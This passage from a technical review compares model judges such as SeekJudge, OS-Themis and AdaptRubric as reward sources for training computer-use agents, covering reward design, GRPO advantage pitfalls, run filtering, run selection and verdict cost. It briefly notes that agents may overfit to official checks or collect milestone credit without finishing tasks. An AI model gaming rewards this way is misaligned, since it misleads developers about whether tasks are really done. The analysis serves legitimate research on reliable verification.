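Wan and colleagues asked whether a model's verdicts can replace the official program's in training. They used three parts of OSWorld (Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and operating system tasks), with 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each. They trained a separate agent for each part, and the official programs measured success on the test tasks. The table gives averages over the three parts:

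| Source of rewards | UI-TARS-1.5-7B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official programs | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

SeekJudge leads the official programs by 3.3 points, about 2.9 times the standard error that Wan and colleagues estimated from repeated training runs. That estimate doesn't account for the choice of tasks, and with so few tasks, a different selection could change the result. Despite SeekJudge's overall lead, the Qwen agent did better with the official rewards on operating system tasks (26.7% against 24.2%).

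The order was reversed on the training tasks, where the Qwen agents succeeded on 56.2% with official rewards and 48.9% with SeekJudge's. The agents trained with official rewards may have learned details of the official checks that didn't help on new tasks. Exact rewards on a dozen or two tasks may be less useful than somewhat noisy rewards on many more, which only a model judge could easily provide.

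SeekJudge had another advantage in this comparison, because the official programs, CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave only pass or fail, while it gave graded scores.

### Partial credit and milestones

Graded rewards can favour the run that made the most progress when all the runs in a group failed.

SeekJudge's reward for a run with $N$ steps combines a score $S$ for the whole run with scores $s_k$ for its steps:

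$$R = S + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k.$$

Because the formula averages the step scores, an agent can't earn more simply by taking more steps. Wan and colleagues compared versions of this reward on the Impress tasks, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the agent:

| Reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Official program, pass or fail | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.1% | 35.9% |
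| SeekJudge, graded | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded with step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |

The graded score alone did slightly worse on test tasks than a pass/fail reward, and adding the step scores raised success by 5.2 points. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so the benefit of the step scores is plausible but not certain. SeekJudge also beat the official program with a pass/fail reward, so its lead on these tasks doesn't depend on graded scores.

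Tang and colleagues also reward individual steps. After each action, a model judges from screenshots taken before and after it whether the action helped. They combine these scores with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same screen in different runs. Their 2-billion-parameter agent solved 20 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks, compared with 17 under GRPO with pass/fail rewards and 13 before training. Because the reward and the algorithm both changed, it's unclear from this comparison which of them helped.

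The system's outcome reward depends on the device. On an emulator, the system reads the app's stored data, and a model also judges the last screen. On a physical phone, the system can't read that data, so the model's verdict is the only outcome reward and there are fewer ways to check it.

Partial credit causes a problem in GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores magnifies small differences. If four failed runs score 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, the first gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only success. If the extra 0.01 is noise from the judge, training strongly reinforces an arbitrary failed run. Developers can avoid this by ignoring groups whose scores are nearly equal, or by dividing by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation.

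Agents can also collect credit for milestones without finishing the task. Keeping a reliable outcome reward alongside the milestones reduces this risk. According to Wan and colleagues, two 2026 methods, ADMIRE (which uses milestones) and StainFlow, add finer-grained rewards to AndroidWorld's official reward instead of replacing it. The two methods' results therefore don't show whether milestones would work when a model also has to judge the outcome.

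### Filtering runs for imitation

A simpler way to use verdicts is to keep the runs that pass and train the agent to imitate them. Li and colleagues collected 15,110 Android runs on generated tasks and filtered them separately with OS-Themis, ZeroGUI and DigiRL. Training on the runs that OS-Themis kept raised success on AndroidWorld by 6.9 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 5.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, more than with either of the other filters. Training on all the runs made both agents worse than before training.

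When a filter rejects a successful run, developers can collect more runs to replace the lost example. In reinforcement learning, the same error can do harm. If two of four runs succeed and the verifier passes only one, the other successful run gets an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages it.

Reinforcement learning can make better use of the same verdicts than imitation because it also learns from failures. Yang and colleagues compared three methods on their small set of applications. Imitating the original agent's passed runs gave a success rate of 22.4%, collecting new runs as the agent improved gave 24.5%, and reinforcement learning gave 27.2%.

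### Choosing among finished runs

Verdicts can also improve results without changing the agent, if the verifier picks one of several runs. In the test by Xiong and colleagues on 113 Android tasks, accepting the first run judged successful gave these results:

| Selection | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| OS-Themis | 62 | 54.9% |
| DigiRL | 68 | 60.2% |
| ZeroGUI | 71 | 62.8% |
| AdaptRubric | 73 | 64.6% |
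| Perfect verifier | 79 | 69.9% |

AdaptRubric closed about 69% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect verifier, but it solved only two more tasks than ZeroGUI. Choosing from eight judged runs raised its result only to 65.5%. Its verdicts are 0 or 1, so it can't rank the runs that pass, and the test used the last passing run.

These gains would be smaller with a single agent. Xiong and colleagues mixed eight runs from a small model with two from a much larger one so that more tasks would have both successes and failures. With only the small model's runs, always choosing the best run would have beaten choosing at random by about 6 points, compared with 20 for the mixed set.

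The number of successes that OS-Themis missed may not fully explain its poor result. If its errors were independent, the first run it accepted on a task where half the runs succeed would be a success about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for a run chosen at random. Its errors probably cluster, so that on some tasks it rejects nearly every successful run and accepts failed ones.

For selection, the worst verifier is one that consistently misjudges a particular task, because more attempts won't help. Scattered false negatives mainly waste time, since the agent has to try again, but they can do more harm when attempts have lasting effects. If the verifier misses a successful purchase, the agent may try again and buy the product twice.

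### The cost of a verdict

Verifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in what they add to the cost of training. The run with 1,024 tasks needed 4,096 verdicts. At the token counts that Xiong and colleagues measured with Qwen3-VL-8B, that many verdicts would use the following amounts:

| Verifier | Tokens for 4,096 verdicts |
|---|---:|
| DigiRL | 68 million |
| AdaptRubric | 78 million |
| ZeroGUI | 291 million |
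| OS-Themis | 709 million |

Judging more runs per task requires more model calls. ZeroGUI's 725 generated tasks, with 64 runs each and four votes per run, require about 186,000 calls. Reusing one rubric for four runs of the same task would cut AdaptRubric's calls from 12 to 6.

Inspecting the live application takes more resources per verdict, but a verifier can reserve it for doubtful cases. During agent training, the trained judge from *VeriCUA* requested this kind of probe on 4.3% of runs, and 3% of its requests failed to start the probe. An untrained judge requested it on 5.7% of runs, and about one in six of its requests failed to start it.

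Time can matter as much as tokens, because training may have to wait for the verdicts. Wan and colleagues reduced this delay by having SeekJudge describe each step while the environment carried out later actions, so only the final judgment had to wait for the end of the run. This cut the time beyond what the agent and environment needed from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, and the whole round from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. Verifiers that choose their evidence only after the run ends, as OS-Themis does when it picks milestones, can start less of their work early.
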